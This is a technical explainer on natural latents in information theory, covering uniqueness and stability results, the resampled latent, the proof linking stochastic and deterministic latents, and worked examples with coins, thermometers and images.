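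A coin of unknown bias behaves the same way. The bias mediates exactly between two long batches of flips. After the first batch, the second doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias however long the batches are. A die has five independent probabilities instead of one, so its second batch adds about 2.5 bits, and longer batches don't remove this error.

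### Kinds and quantities

Errors can be much smaller when the thing the observables share comes in separate kinds. The following two calculations are not from the literature.

Suppose a hidden state is on or off with equal probability, and each reading of it is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. One reading leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the state, but five leave only 0.007. If X1 and X2 are batches of five readings, the state is a natural latent to within 0.007 bits, and any other equally natural latent differs from it at most 1% of the time. More readings reduce the error further, as they did for the types of coin from the mint.

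Suppose two thermometers measure the same room, where the temperature varies over many degrees. The difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 0.1°C. The exact temperature can't be a natural latent, because neither thermometer determines it. But we can average the two readings and report which step of a scale the average falls in.

| Width of each step | Mediation error | Redundancy error for each thermometer | Uncertainty the theorem allows |
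|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2°C | 0.26 bits | 0.65 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 0.3°C | 0.41 bits | 0.43 bits | 1.3 bits |
| 0.4°C | 0.60 bits | 0.33 bits | 1.3 bits |
| 1.0°C | 1.54 bits | 0.13 bits | 1.8 bits |

Fine steps explain more of what the thermometers share, but one thermometer's reading is often not enough to identify the right step. Wide steps are easier to identify but leave more of what the thermometers share unexplained. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* argues that, among latents that are otherwise as good as possible, entropy alone determines the balance between these two errors.

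The choice of where the steps start is arbitrary, so different candidates can be equally natural. One might have steps from 20.0 to 20.3°C, from 20.3 to 20.6°C and so on, while another has steps from 20.15 to 20.45°C and so on. Someone who knows the step on one scale still has one bit of uncertainty about the step on the other, and will guess wrong half the time. The theorem's upper bound here is 1.3 bits, only slightly above the actual uncertainty.

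Better thermometers allow narrower steps, which make the disagreements between the two scales smaller because the steps in question always overlap. But the scales still put half of all temperatures in steps that don't correspond. This tie is harmless for predicting the temperature. It can matter when a rule treats everything in one step differently from everything in the next, as a rule about "hot" water does.

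### What stochastic latents guarantee

The clean uniqueness result applies only to deterministic latents. Wentworth and Lorell began with a version for stochastic latents, in a paper of March 2025, and the guarantee there is weaker. If M mediates and R satisfies the weaker redundancy condition, then R reveals almost nothing about the observables to someone who already knows M:

I(R;X1,X2|M) ≤ mediation error of M + sum of redundancy errors of R

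This requires M and R to be connected only through the observables. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* derives both the deterministic and stochastic versions by algebra instead of diagrams. The algebra is much the same for both. M nearly determines R in the deterministic version, but in the stochastic version R may remain highly uncertain given M, as long as whatever remains uncertain about R has no bearing on the observables.

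A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) suggested the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goose pimples. Given the temperature, fogging and goose pimples are independent. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature by looking at the skin. So temperature is approximately a stochastic natural latent, although nobody could tell the exact temperature from a foggy mirror. The corresponding deterministic latent is roughly whether the room is at a temperature where the mirror fogs. Another reader added that the example works only if fogging and goose pimples have about the same temperature threshold.

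The weaker guarantee gives less support to the argument about ties. Two stochastic latents could support the same predictions about the mirror and the skin even though one has the value 14°C and the other 17°C. An instruction that depends on whether the room is above 15°C would then have a different result under each latent. Wentworth and Lorell later wrote that relying on stochastic latents had left "this ugly and confusing caveat on everything throughout the paper".

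### Building a latent by resampling

Finding out whether a set of observables has a natural latent would in principle require searching every possible variable. Wentworth and Lorell found a shortcut, which is to test the resampled latent X′. It consists of one new draw for each observable given all the others.

If there is a natural latent, each observable contains the latent's value and some private noise. Resampling replaces the noise but preserves the value, because the other observables reveal it. X′ therefore has roughly the same information about the observables as the natural latent does.

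If X′ has a small redundancy error, its mediation error is guaranteed to be small too. X′ includes a replacement for X1 that has exactly the same statistical relationship to the other observables as X1 has, so knowing X′ leaves no more uncertainty about them than knowing X1 does. X1 can therefore add no more information about them to X′ than X′ can add to X1, and the amount X′ can add to X1 is the redundancy error.

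Wentworth and Lorell also prove that X′ can't be much worse than the best latent. Suppose there are at least three observables, and some latent has mediation error m and strong redundancy error s. "Strong" means that any single observable must reveal nearly everything that all of them together reveal about the latent. Then

strong redundancy error of X′ ≤ 9m + 7s

If X′ has a large error, so does every other latent, to within these factors. Measuring the error of X′ can therefore show that no good natural latent exists.

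The test used 24 noisy measurements of one quantity. The quantity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the table, the weak redundancy error is what one measurement adds when the other 23 are known, and the strong error is what the other 23 add when only that one is known.

| Error | The quantity itself | Resampled latent |
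|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 bits | 0.001 bits |
| Weak redundancy | 0.030 bits | 0.030 bits |
| Strong redundancy | 2.139 bits | 2.131 bits |

The resampled latent is about as good as the quantity that generated the data, even though the method used only the distribution of the measurements. But neither is close to natural in the strong sense. One measurement reduces the variance of the quantity from 1 to 1/5, and all 24 reduce it to 1/97, so the other 23 add ½ log₂(97/5), or 2.14 bits, of information about it.

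This result rules out any latent with 9m + 7s below 2.13 bits. If the two errors are equal, each is at least 0.133 bits. The earlier Gaussian limit is slightly stronger here. Any two of the measurements have a correlation of 0.8, so no latent over the pair has all its errors below 0.16 bits. Adding the other 22 measurements can't make the errors smaller.

With a redundancy error of 2 bits, the theorem doesn't guarantee any agreement between two such latents. It doubles the error, which allows them to differ by about 4.3 bits. That is more than all 24 measurements together contain about the quantity, which is only 3.3 bits, and a yes-or-no concept contains at most one bit.

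The weak redundancy error is much smaller, at 0.030 bits, but it counts once for every measurement in a proof of agreement that starts from it, which brings the total to 0.73 bits. Grouping the measurements into two batches of 12, as Wentworth and Lorell did with the die, gives a redundancy error of 0.49 bits per batch and a total of about one bit. These methods guarantee that between two-thirds and four-fifths of the 3.3 bits are common to the two latents, but neither reduces the error to the 0.01 bits that would make contested cases rare.

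### The proof that links the two kinds of latent

If every good stochastic latent had a deterministic counterpart that was nearly as good, researchers could work only with deterministic latents and lose little. It is easy to prove that such a counterpart exists when the errors are zero, but the proof for approximate latents took much longer. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for an answer.

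They announced a proof of their own that August. It started with a stochastic latent and resampled it given one observable, so that the latent satisfied one redundancy condition exactly. It then adjusted the latent until no error could be reduced without increasing another, and merged latent values that implied the same predictions. This produced a deterministic latent with errors at most about nine times as large as the original errors. Because of this result, Wentworth and Lorell wrote their September 2025 paper entirely in terms of deterministic latents.

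Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), describe working through the proof to try to improve the factor of nine. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in the step claiming that resampling approximately preserves redundancy when errors are measured by KL divergence. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* repaired that step for a different measure, which compares each of two distributions with their average and so never exceeds one bit. It left open whether the rest of the theory should switch to that measure.

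The flaw did not affect the uniqueness theorem, whose proof does not use stochastic latents. But because of the flaw, nobody knew how much generality the theorem lacked.

In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof for two observables with finitely many values. For some fixed constant C,

total error of the best deterministic latent ≤ C × total error of any stochastic latent

where the total error is the mediation error plus both redundancy errors. Lorell had spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The first version had C = 1771, and he didn't offer a version in prose. The main risk with such a proof is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. Another researcher, who had already formalized the conjecture independently, used Lorell's files to prove that version too, which makes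 such a mismatch unlikely.

Within two months, contributors reported reducing C to 698 and then to 96, and one extended the result to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are. C can't be below about 1.95. Lorell expects the true value is between 2 and 5.

Whether C is 2 or 96 matters in practice. Guaranteeing a deterministic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits would require a stochastic latent with a total error below 0.005 bits if C were 2, but below 0.0001 bits if C is 96. For the two thermometers, the smallest possible total error for a stochastic latent is about 0.62 bits. Rounding the average to steps of 0.36°C gives a deterministic latent with a total error of 1.25 bits, about twice as much. The proven bound, with C = 96, is 60 bits, which is too loose to be useful here.

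The proof also allows the deterministic latent to exchange one kind of error for another, and some exchange is unavoidable. Suppose two yes-or-no observables, X1 and X2, agree 90% of the time. A stochastic latent could reveal X1 on a random 1% of occasions and be blank otherwise. Its mediation error would be 0.526 bits, slightly lower than a constant's 0.531, and its redundancy errors would total 0.005 bits. No deterministic latent can match both figures, because a constant has a higher mediation error and any other function of the observables has redundancy errors that total at least 0.469 bits. A deterministic latent has no randomness of its own, so it can't reveal X1 on only a random 1% of occasions.

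### Measuring the errors in data

The errors are harder to measure in real data than in the hand-specified distributions discussed so far, because estimating mutual information directly takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests looking in a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Any one of them is then a stochastic natural latent over the others, so this test doesn't require searching for a hidden variable. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes fixing the entropy of the latent and maximizing the sum of its mutual information with each observable. For a deterministic latent of a given entropy, this minimizes the mediation error and the total redundancy error at the same time.

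Kleinman and colleagues came close to such a measurement with a neural network trained to separate what two images have in common from what is unique to each. Training penalizes the network if the common part computed from one image differs from the common part computed from the other, which is an approximate redundancy condition. In one test, the images were computer-generated scenes of an object in a room. Each pair showed an object of the same shape and size from the same angle, but the colors of the floor, wall and object varied independently.

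The common part contained about 8.5 of the 8.9 bits needed to specify shape, size and angle, and almost nothing about the colors. The images are independent given the three shared factors, so if the estimates are accurate, the mediation error is at most the missing 0.4 bits. This is a good result for a learned representation, but even with perfect redundancy, an error of 0.4 bits would allow a rival latent to differ from the learned one on nearly a fifth of the images.

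The conditions were also favorable. Kleinman and colleagues show that the shared factors are exactly the Gács-Körner common variable when the other factors are independent and the image determines every factor. They built their datasets to have shared factors of this kind. Photographs of real rooms contain noise, and lighting or dirt on a lens may make some factors impossible to recover exactly.

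Measured errors are least reliable for rare cases, which is where ties cause trouble. If someone estimates the mediation error of C1 from 100 coins and none is fair, the estimate will be practically zero. But if 3% of the mint's coins were fair, a sample of 100 would still miss them all about 5% of the time, and the true error would be 0.165 bits. Ruling out an error above 0.01 bits with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 coins, none of them fair.

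Neither the Gaussian test nor the image experiment involves a contested human concept. To measure the errors for "honest", someone would have to decide what the observables are and how to divide them, then collect enough examples of ant traps and military ambushes to estimate how often they occur. Even accurate measurements can go out of date. For example, errors measured on patients' pulses and reflexes would have become outdated once hospitals had ventilators.
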